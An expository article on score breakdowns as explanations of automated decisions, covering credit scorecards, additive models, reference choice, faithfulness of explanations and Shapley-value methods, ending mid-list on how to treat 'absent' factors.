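# Score breakdowns as explanations of automated decisions, and how they relate to a model's reasoning

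## What a score breakdown is and what it can claim

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or largely prepares, from data about a case. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and public agencies to pick out benefit claims for checking. Many of these systems turn facts about the case (the inputs) into a single number (the score) and compare it with a fixed threshold. In some organisations, a human reviewer then confirms or overturns the result.

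A score breakdown lists a score's components with an amount beside each. It is one of the most common ways to explain a scored decision. In some fields the law also requires organisations to give reasons, as US creditors must when they refuse an applicant.

### A refusal at 62 points

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants out of 100, with up to 40 points for payment history, 30 for debt and 30 for length of credit history. The pass mark is 70. One applicant gets 30 for payment history, 12 for debt and 20 for length of history, for a total of 62, so the lender refuses the loan.

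The breakdown shows that the applicant lost 10 points on payment history, 18 on debt and 10 on length of history. It also lets anyone check that the three marks add up to 62 and that 62 is below the threshold of 70, which would expose a mistake in the addition or in applying the threshold.

The breakdown does not show why debt earned 12. The lender may have looked at the total owed or at the share of the credit limit in use. It may have taken the mark from a fixed table or from a machine-learning model. The debt may belong to somebody else with the same name. The line would read "debt: 12 of 30" in every case. The breakdown also does not show that debt caused the refusal, although debt lost the most points. The applicant fell 8 points short and could have gained at least 10 more under any heading, so a better mark under any one of them could have been enough. If a loan officer reviewed the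 case, the breakdown does not include the officer's reasons.

Real breakdowns can look much like this one. The new score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria. For one criterion, according to PwC Legal, a consumer with no payment disruption (such as a default or an insolvency filing) receives 264 points, and a consumer who has only just resolved one receives 100. SCHUFA says people will be able to calculate their own score from their data.

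### Three kinds of component

A component is anything the breakdown assigns an amount to. It may be an input factor, which is a fact given to the model, such as how much an applicant owes. It may be a sub-score, which the system produces for one criterion or stage and then combines with others. Or it may be an internal part of the model, such as a neuron (one of the small computing units in a neural network) or a layer of neurons.

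A line labeled "debt" in a score breakdown can show either a sub-score or the contribution of an input factor, and the two mean different things. A sub-score, such as "Debt: 12 of 30", is a number the system produced while calculating the total. A contribution, such as "Debt: −6", usually reports the result of a kind of experiment, in which an analyst replaced the applicant's debt figure with another and recorded how the score changed. The model itself may never have computed a separate score for debt.

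Analysts work out amounts for input factors and for internal parts in much the same way. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the methods and found the same few techniques in both groups. In one of these, perturbation, analysts cover part of an image with a grey square, or disturb a neuron, and measure the change in the output. The paper also covers methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, to explain how the model came to be the way it is. Its scheme does not include sub-scores. Attribution methods estimate an amount after the model has produced its output, whereas a sub-score exists before anyone asks for an explanation.

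### Contributions need a reference

The question "How much did debt matter?" can be answered only relative to a comparison. A contribution is the amount that a breakdown assigns to one component, measured against a stated reference (or baseline), which is the case or population used for comparison. The table compares the same applicant with three references. The two averages are invented for illustration.

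| Reference | Its score | Payment history | Debt | Length of history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks (40, 30, 30) | 100 | −10 | −18 | −10 | −38 |
| Average accepted applicant (32, 14, 28) | 74 | −2 | −2 | −8 | −12 |
| Average of all applicants (24, 15, 18) | 57 | +6 | −3 | +2 | +5 |

Debt is the largest problem when this applicant is compared with full marks. When the comparison is with the applicants the lender accepted, debt hardly matters and a short credit history accounts for two thirds of the gap. This applicant is better than the average of everyone who applied. All three rows are correct. Even the marks the lender prints are measured from a reference, an applicant with no points.

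The rows share a form that Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write out in general. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for the case *x*, let *φ*₀ be the output for the reference, and let *φ*₁ to *φ*ₘ be the contributions of the *m* factors. Then

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₘ

For the second row of the table, this is 62 = 74 − 2 − 2 − 8. The contributions add up to the difference between two outputs, so changing *φ*₀ changes their total.

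People's everyday explanations also depend on a comparison. They always answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", according to Miller's review of the social-science literature, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites. Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference to fit the question. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays. They tried this on a model of loan default that had given a rejected borrower a risk score of 0.28. Against all applications, the borrower's income, credit score and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00. Against the accepted applications, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These amounts are small, but a reader of the first breakdown would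 have concluded that income played no part in the rejection.

For images, researchers have often used an all-black picture as a neutral reference. For records made of separate fields, such as a credit file, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a neutral reference rarely exists, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result.

The best evidence on how much this matters for credit comes from Sudjianto and Burakov's *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They simulated credit records, trained a model to estimate each applicant's log-odds of default, and refused the riskiest 20 percent. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a higher score means a higher risk, and an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They explained each refusal twice, comparing the applicant each time with 50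 applicants who had narrowly passed. The first 50 were chosen at random, and the second 50 were those the model's decision trees grouped most often with the refused applicant.

One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit (credit cards and similar lines). When the applicant was compared with the random group, delinquency contributed +1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. When the applicant was compared with the similar group, delinquency contributed +0.61 and revolving credit +1.14. The leading reason for the refusal changed because the comparison group did, while the applicant and the model stayed the same. Members of the random group also used 53 percent of their credit on average, so the applicant's credit use contributed almost nothing, and only about half of them had any delinquency. Every member of the similar group had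 a delinquency, but they used just 27 percent of their credit.

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the swing was unusually large, but changing the references also changed the leading factor for 32 percent of the refused applicants. When they kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading factor changed for only about 7 percent. The choice of reference mattered more than the model's errors. The 32 percent figure depends on the simulated population and the two ways of choosing references, so how often that choice would change the leading factor at a real lender is an open question.

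### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text, but highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked. So neither users' approval of an explanation nor their improved performance is evidence that it is faithful.

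An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it as a fact about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information, so they call for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

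Researchers define faithfulness in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as accuracy about the model's "reasoning process", whereas Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask for accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. They also show that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, a test of faithfulness has to begin with what the explanation claims about the model. That seems right, and for score breakdowns it means distinguishing two sorts of claim.

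### Behavioural claims and process claims

A behavioural claim describes how a model's output changes when its inputs change, while a process claim describes the steps and intermediate results that led to that output.

Two simple programs show the difference. Program A adds up an applicant's marks for payment history, debt and length of credit history, and refuses anyone who scores below 70 out of 100. Program B counts the points lost on each mark in that order, and refuses as soon as the losses pass 30. The two programs accept and refuse exactly the same people. An applicant with 20 of 40 for payment history and 15 of 30 for debt has already lost 35 points. The claim that this applicant would be refused whatever the length of their credit history is behavioural, and it is true of both programs. "The program took the length of your credit history into account" is a process claim. It is true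 of program A but false of program B, which stopped after debt. Comparing their decisions on any number of applications would not show which program was which.

The same holds for large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that two models can compute identical outputs in radically different ways, one from sound evidence and the other from a brittle shortcut. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Many tests of explanations ignore this difference. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same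 predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that programs A and B contradict.

A breakdown over input factors supports a claim about the model's behaviour, namely how much the score moves from a chosen reference when particular inputs change. Barez and colleagues say that input-attribution methods in general identify which inputs matter but leave open what the model does with them. The exception is a model that computes its score as a sum, where the contributions can be the actual numbers the computer added.

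A breakdown into sub-scores describes only the last step of the process that produced the score. "30, 12 and 20 make 62" describes how the lender's system reached the total, provided that the system did combine the marks this way. The sum doesn't show how the system arrived at the 12.

Breakdowns over internal parts are also meant to support process claims, which are the hardest to establish. An analyst who disables a neuron and sees the output drop learns that the output depends on that neuron, but needs further evidence to learn what the neuron computes and which other parts do similar work. Barez and colleagues warn that such analyses often find one causal pathway and miss others. There may also be more than one right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list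 every candidate explanation. They found that several different algorithms fitted the same network by the field's own criteria.

### Who reads a breakdown

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the readers of explanations by what they want to do. The person affected by a decision wants to understand it, and perhaps to contest it or do better next time. Behavioural claims suit this reader, especially claims that link a change in the inputs to a different outcome. Knowing that 8 more points under any heading would have changed the decision is more useful to a refused applicant than an account of the lender's software.

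A complete list of points may still be inadequate for this reader. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating fell under the new SCHUFA score although their finances had not changed. One of them said the drop was neither transparent nor justified. Complaints cannot show how common the experience is, but they do show that people can object to the rule that assigns the points, and confirming that the points add up correctly does not answer that objection.

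A case reviewer, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide whether to accept the score. Reviewers usually know the field well but know little about the model. A breakdown helps if it shows that the score depends on something the reviewer knows is wrong or out of date.

An auditor checks on someone else's behalf, across many cases, whether the system is fair, reliable and compliant with the rules. Dhar and colleagues think auditors may need evidence about process as well as behaviour, yet they name only developers as the best-fit users of the methods they list for tracing a model's internal steps. Auditors also have to confirm that the breakdown is of the score that decided the case. SCHUFA presents its new score as one that both consumers and companies see, but ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reports on an investigation that found the bureau also works with scores consumers do not see. If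 a decision rested on one of those scores, even an accurate breakdown of the visible score would not explain it.

Developers have the most use for process claims because they want to find and fix faults. If the model penalizes debt too heavily, a developer needs to know which step is responsible, because changing the wrong step could leave the fault in place and alter scores that were correct.

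## Scores that are sums: scorecards and additive models

A breakdown over input factors can support a process claim when the model computes its score as a sum. The oldest common model of this kind is the credit scorecard, a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. Lenders were using statistical scorecards by the 1950s, according to *Non-Linearity of Scorecard Log-Odds* (McDonald, Smith and colleagues, 2017). *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that anyone can work out a scorecard's score by hand.

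### From odds to points

Lenders usually build a scorecard with logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of an outcome, here repayment, as a sum. A higher score therefore means a lower risk.

The analyst first cuts each factor into ranges, called bins, and gives each bin a weight of evidence. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) sets out the usual formula:

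weight of evidence = ln (share of all repaid loans in the bin ÷ share of all defaulted loans in the bin)

Suppose applicants with one late payment in the past year account for 8 percent of repaid loans and 16 percent of defaulted loans. The weight of evidence for that bin is ln(8/16), or −0.69. Logistic regression then fits the coefficients for all the factors together, and each coefficient multiplies its factor's weights. With a coefficient of 0.866, the late payment lowers the applicant's log-odds of repaying by 0.60.

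The lender then converts log-odds into points:

score = offset + scaling factor × ln(odds)

The lender sets the two constants, a scaling factor and an offset, by choosing how many points double the odds and which score corresponds to which odds. A common choice, and the default in the R functions *scale_double_odds* and *scaled.score*, is 20 points to double the odds and a score of 600 at odds of 50 to 1. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the log-odds, so the scaling factor is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487. With these values, a score of 620 means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1.

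An invented applicant might score as follows.

| Part of the score | Log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base (the same for everyone) | 3.00 | 573.7 |
| One late payment in the past year | −0.60 | −17.3 |
| 45 percent of credit limit in use | −0.30 | −8.7 |
| 15 years of credit history | +0.45 | +13.0 |
| Total | 2.55 | 560.7 |

The base is the offset plus 28.85 times the regression's constant term, which is 3.00. Every other line is 28.85 times that line's contribution to the log-odds. The total corresponds to odds of about 12.8 to 1 in favor of repayment, or a 7 percent risk of default.

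### One curve per factor

On a scorecard, the points for a factor go up or down in steps, one for each bin. A generalized additive model replaces the steps with a curve of any shape:

ln(odds) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *x*₁ is the applicant's value for one factor, and *f*₁ is the curve that turns that value into an amount. The same form works for quantities such as prices, where the sum can be the prediction itself. A reader can plot each curve to see what the model does with that factor for every possible applicant.

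*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model that learns its curves by boosting, a method that builds a model from many small corrections. The program slightly corrects the curve for one factor, then the next, and cycles through all the factors many times. The corrections are so small that the order of the factors hardly matters. After training, each curve is a lookup table. To score an applicant, the program looks up one number per factor, adds the numbers and converts the sum into a probability.

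An EBM can also include terms for pairs of factors:

ln(odds) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

These terms capture interactions, which are effects that depend on two factors together. For example, heavy credit use might be a worse sign in someone with a short credit history. The breakdown then has a line for "credit use and length of history", which is as exact as the others. But to give a single amount for credit use, somebody has to decide how much of the shared line to count toward it.

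### Layers and segments

Additive models can also have more structure than a single sum. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built one in two layers for a public contest held by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 factors each. Chen and colleagues sorted the factors into ten groups, or subscales, such as delinquency and the age of the applicant's accounts. In each group, a small additive model estimates the risk of default from that group's factors alone:

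*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ))

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. A second layer weights the ten estimates, adds them and converts the result again:

*r* = σ(*b* + *α*₁*r*₁ + *α*₂*r*₂ + … + *α*₁₀*r*₁₀)

Each *r*ₖ is a sub-score with its own meaning and contributes *α*ₖ*r*ₖ to the final log-odds. For one applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2 percent, delinquency contributed 1.973 and the age of accounts 1.947.

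Both layers are exact sums, but because σ comes between them, a factor's effect on the final score depends on the other factors in its group. Chen and colleagues therefore pick the two largest groups and then the two largest items within each. For this applicant, two of the four items were that accounts had been on file for an average of "48 months or less" and "69 months or less". These count the same fact twice because the model gives points for overlapping ranges.

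Lenders may also use different additive models for different segments of the population, such as people with a past delinquency and everyone else. This can improve predictions, because the same fact may matter more in one segment than in another. But a breakdown measured against the segment's average leaves out the effect of being placed in that segment. Suppose the average score is 600 overall but 540 in the delinquency segment, and an applicant in that segment scores 555. The applicant's factors add up to +15 relative to the segment's average, although the score is 45 points below the overall average.

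Fahner, of FICO, addresses this in *Creating Palatable Local Score Explanations for Tree-Segmented Generalized Additive Models* by separating the two effects, which in the example are −60 for the segment and +15 for the factors within it. Fahner then divides the segment's amount among the factors that placed the applicant there, using Shapley values, a method for sharing out a joint effect. The lines add up to the score again, but the scoring model itself added only the ones from within the segment.

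### Points, odds and percentages

Contributions add up in log-odds and in points, but not in probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of information that raises an applicant's risk of default from 10 to 20 percent, which is a contribution of 0.81 in log-odds. The same contribution would raise a risk of 50 percent to 69 percent, and a risk of 1 percent to just over 2 percent. A statement such as "Your debt added 10 percentage points" is therefore true only for a particular starting risk.

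ComplyAdvantage, which sells software for screening people against watch lists, gives each match a percentage score from a logistic regression with seven factors, including exact names, year of birth and how rare the name is. The company's help page, *Is the Match Score Fully Explainable?* (2026), warns that the factor values do not add up to the percentage, and that a factor worth 60 points in one match might be worth only 5 in another. This is because the contributions add up in log-odds, so a contribution of 2.77 raises one match from 20 to 80 percent but another only from 95 to 99.7 percent.

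The page's answer to its own question is "Yes". Clients see which factors mattered, in which direction and how strongly, but ComplyAdvantage does not disclose the exact weights or raw amounts to them. An exact sum exists, but only the company's staff can check it, so a client's auditor has to trust that it is correct.

A sum can also be correct when the odds it represents are wrong. McDonald and colleagues at Lloyds Banking Group examined one of the bank's scorecards and found that it ranked people well, but that its predicted log-odds differed systematically from the actual log-odds. This error matters little if the bank only wants to accept the safest applicants, but it matters a good deal if the bank uses the odds to decide how much money to set aside for losses.

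In *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025) found a similar problem when they converted a machine-learning model's output into points. They wanted 650 points to stand for odds of 4.7 to 1, but with the usual straight-line conversion, borrowers near 650 had odds of 6.6 to 1. A curved conversion brought the odds to 4.3 to 1, though a breakdown of the points would have added up to the score under either conversion.

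### Equal sums with different lines

Even in an additive model, the scores do not determine the amount on each line of the breakdown. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, start with the simplest reason, which is that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes two lines of every breakdown but leaves every score the same. Analysts usually deal with this by centring the curves so that each averages zero over the population.

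Another convention is to spread the base points evenly over the factors, as MathWorks' scorecard software does by default (*formatpoints*). The scorecards in *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) instead give the worst bin of every factor the same number of points. The table applies three conventions to the applicant who scored 560.7, assuming that the worst bins have log-odds of −1.20 for payment history, −0.80 for credit use and −0.70 for length of history.

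| Convention | Base | Payment history | Credit use | Length of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base on its own line | 573.7 | −17.3 | −8.7 | +13.0 |
| Base spread over the factors | none | 173.9 | 182.6 | 204.2 |
| Worst bin of each factor earns zero | 495.8 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 33.2 |

Payment history has the lowest amount in the first two rows, and credit use has the lowest in the third. A lender that explains refusals by citing the factor with the lowest amount would therefore give this applicant a different reason under the third convention.

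Correlated factors cause a deeper problem, which no convention about zero removes. If two factors nearly always move together, the data show their joint contribution but not how to divide it between them. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of housing data, where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. Shifting weight from one curve to the other barely changes the model's predictions.

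Credit data have the same feature. When a lender cannot match an applicant's address to a credit bureau's records, several factors go missing at once, so their "missing" bins tend to occur together. McDonald and colleagues explain that regression then spreads the weight over several bins. In extreme cases, a bin's weight has the opposite sign from the one an analyst would expect, to offset an oversized weight elsewhere. Dropping correlated bins is a remedy, but in the Lloyds scorecard, removing all correlations above 0.1 cut the Gini coefficient, a measure of how well the scores rank people, by about half.

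Zhang, Martinelli and John show that two additive models can predict almost equally well using different factors. They simulated an outcome that depended directly on three factors and trained one model on those three. They trained a second model after replacing one of the three with another factor that had helped to generate the replaced one. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. A score breakdown from one model would include a line for a factor that the other model did not use.

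Pairwise terms can mislead in the same way. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) gives an example in which the true formula is *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the two factors are always equal. Each factor's own curve comes out as *x*², so the two curves together count the effect twice, and the pairwise term has to be −*x*₁*x*₂ to correct the total. The total is then right, but the pairwise term shows the reverse of the true relationship.

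Each line of an exact breakdown shows how much a factor contributed to the score in one particular model. It is weaker evidence about borrowers, because an equally accurate model might have divided the score differently. When two factors are strongly correlated, an auditor should read their lines together.

### What lies behind an input

A score breakdown does not check whether its inputs are correct. MathWorks deliberately feeds its example scorecard bad data, including an applicant whose age is −100. The software treats this age as missing and awards 64.98 points for it, more than the 60.01 it gives a 39-year-old. The applicant's points still add up to the correct total of 551.79.

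An input may also be the output of another model. One of the 23 factors in FICO's contest data is an "external risk estimate", which combines several markers of risk into a single number. Chen and colleagues can show exactly how many points their model gives for any value of this estimate. A value of 33, for instance, earns 1.799 points. But even a complete record of their model's calculation cannot explain why the estimate was 33, because the estimate was calculated outside their model.

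### The case for using only such models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when decisions have serious consequences, organisations should use models people can understand in the first place. Rudin thinks explaining black boxes (models too complicated or too secret for people to follow) afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm to society.

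One concern is that a separate explanation may not match the model. Chen, Rudin and colleagues point to the messages that accompany consumer credit scores. The same person may be praised for using little credit and warned about having fewer than five accounts, and not know whether to borrow more or less. An additive model would show how much each fact contributed to the score, on one scale, so the reader could compare them.

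One reply is that additive models do not suit some inputs. Each fact in a credit file means something on its own, but the brightness of one pixel in a medical scan means almost nothing without the pixels around it. A model with a separate curve for each pixel would be inaccurate and useless to a doctor. Rudin nevertheless includes computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes. Those models could not be sums over pixels, however.

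The other reply is that a simpler model may be less accurate. If it makes more mistakes, lenders will refuse loans to some people who would have repaid them, and a clear explanation does little to make up for that. Researchers can measure how often simpler models are less accurate on tabular data, meaning records made of separate fields.

On FICO's contest data, Chen and colleagues found no loss in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Their two-layer model reached 0.806. The best results for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and for ordinary neural networks were both 0.800.

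Broader comparisons with boosted trees mostly find small gaps. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC over 40 datasets of 0.9188 for the EBM, 0.9174 for LightGBM (another boosted-tree method) and 0.9168 for XGBoost. The EBM's lead comes from 16 synthetic datasets; the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models on heart-disease screening and found the EBM statistically equivalent to nearly every alternative. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the newer neural models took 19 minutes.

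Tabular foundation models have changed the comparison. These newer models are large neural networks that train on many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one. The main public leaderboard is TabArena, which *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as 51 datasets from ten domains, including finance and healthcare. It ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one method beats the other. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced it, LightGBM was close to the top. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten were all foundation models or systems that automatically select and combine models.

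*TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings as of November 2026. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was, on average.

| Method | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |

These ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM on about two datasets in three, though by little on average. Kumo-Tabular beats the EBM almost every time, and by much more. So the claim that interpretable models are just as accurate is roughly true when they are compared with boosted trees, but not when they are compared with the best models of late 2026. The gap may still be negligible on a particular dataset, as it was for heart disease, although that test did not include the current best models.

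Part of what additive models miss is interactions between factors. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) started with models with one fixed curve per factor, then let a factor's curve change when another factor crossed a threshold. This closed a median of 37 percent of the gap to XGBoost when predicting quantities and 31 percent when predicting categories, but each extra condition gives the reader more to follow.

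An organisation cannot know in advance which model will work best on its data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reveal which would do best. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, moving to more complex ones step by step, and measuring the improvement at each step. A lender has good reason to use a foundation model if it makes far fewer mistakes on the lender's own applicants, but the lender then gives up a breakdown that is also the calculation of the score.

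## Shapley values: dividing a score that is not a sum

When a lender uses boosted trees or a foundation model, an analyst has to work out each factor's contribution by running the model on altered copies of the applicant's record. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Here the participants are the factors, and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

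### Averaging over every order

Interactions between factors make the score difficult to divide. Suppose a model computes *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, so the case (2, 3) scores 6. The reference case (1, 1) scores 1, which leaves 5 points to divide between the factors. If *x*₁ is changed first, from 1 to 2, the score rises by 1 point, and changing *x*₂ from 1 to 3 then adds 4. In the opposite order, *x*₂ adds 2 points and *x*₁ adds 3.

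There is no reason in the model to prefer one order over the other, so the Shapley value averages each factor's points across both orders. The first factor gets (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2 points and the second gets (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3, for a total of 5.

For a model with *d* factors, the contribution of factor *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out factor *i*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in the set. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The value function, *v*(*S*), is the model's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are "absent". In the example, an absent factor takes its value from the reference. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before factor *i*, and the second is what factor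 *i* adds when it joins them.

The table divides the same score of 6 with three different references.

| Reference | Its score | First factor alone | Second factor alone | Joint effect | Contribution of first | Contribution of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The breakdown changes with the reference, as it did for the loan applicant. In the last row, the second factor contributes nothing because the reference has the same value for it as the case being explained.

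The middle columns show what each factor adds when only that factor changes, and what is left over when both change. The Shapley method splits this joint effect equally between the two factors, which can hide the interaction. In the first row, neither factor adds anything alone, so all 6 points come from the interaction, and each factor gets 3. The additive model 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ would also give contributions of 3 and 3. But setting the first factor back to 0 would lower the score by 3 points in the additive model and by all 6 in the multiplicative one.

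An analyst can avoid this by giving joint effects their own lines, as the explainable boosting machine does with its pairwise terms. But this makes the breakdown longer. The 23 factors in FICO's contest data form 253 pairs, not counting larger groups, so someone has to choose which interactions to show.

Whether factors interact depends on the scale of the score. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplying model is a sum, because ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3. With (1, 1) as the reference, the two factors contribute 0.69 and 1.10, with no joint effect. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares breakdowns of one model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision. The breakdowns sometimes differed in which factor mattered most, and even in whether a factor raised or lowered the result.

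### The properties that single it out

For any given value function, the Shapley value is the only division that has all four of the following properties. The contributions add up to the whole difference (efficiency). Two factors with interchangeable roles get equal amounts (symmetry). A factor that never changes the value gets zero (dummy). If a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of their contributions (linearity).

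Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized the method as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, using a somewhat different list of properties. Their main addition was consistency, which requires that a factor's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the factor adds at least as much as before in every combination. They also argued that symmetry was unnecessary because the other properties implied it.

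Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that this is wrong. Suppose a model multiplies three factors, each equal to 1 with a reference value of 0. A method that always switches the factors from 0 to 1 in the same order gives the whole score to the last factor switched, yet still satisfies Lundberg and Lee's list. Adding symmetry back to the list makes the theorem correct, and each factor then gets one third.

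Their other objection matters more to anyone who reads a breakdown. By the theorem, each value function has exactly one fair division, but the analyst chooses the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi found that researchers had made this choice in many ways, with very different results, and concluded that the formula's uniqueness means little in practice.

When factors can take intermediate values, there is also a choice of method. Integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks, has the same four properties. It moves all the factors together from the reference to the case in tiny steps and adds up each factor's effect along the way. For the model (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³, the case (5, 1) and the reference (0, 0), there are 216 points to divide. The Shapley value gives the factors 170 and 46, whereas integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36, which is the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs.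 An analyst who thinks contributions should be proportional to the inputs in such a case has a reason to prefer integrated gradients, but the four properties do not favor either method.

### Reducing the number of runs

Each factor is either in *S* or not, so an exact calculation has to evaluate the value function for 2ᵈ sets. That means 4 sets for two factors, 1,024 for ten and about 8.4 million for the 23 in FICO's data. If the analyst averages over 100 reference applicants, the model has to run up to 100 times for each set.

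KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the contributions that best predict the value function as a sum:

*v*(*S*) ≈ *v*(∅) + the contributions of the factors in *S*

Here ∅ is the empty set, with every factor absent. The regression minimizes the squared errors, with this weight for each set:

weight of *S* = (*d* − 1) ÷ [ (number of sets of that size) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|) ]

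With ten factors, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up exactly.

In the multiplying example with reference (1, 1), the first factor alone adds 1 and the second alone adds 2. The regression finds the two numbers closest to 1 and 2 that add up to 5. These are 2 and 3, the Shapley values. The regression saves time with many factors because the analyst can fit it to a sample of the sets. KernelSHAP works with any model because it needs only the outputs, but its results are estimates and can vary from run to run.

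TreeSHAP gives up that generality for speed and works only on decision trees and sums of trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) sets out the algorithm. A tree's output depends only on which leaf, or end point, a case reaches. Where a tree splits on an absent factor, the case goes down both branches, in proportion to the training cases that took each. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once, tracking what share of all the sets reaches each leaf, instead of repeating the process for every set. It then adds the results for all the trees, as linearity allows.

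The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, this is on the order of 1.2 million steps, however many factors the credit file contains.

### What "absent" means

Most models cannot run with a factor missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, a paper from September 2026, still says that there is no single correct way to do this. The main options are these:

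- A fixed reference fills in the values of one chosen case.
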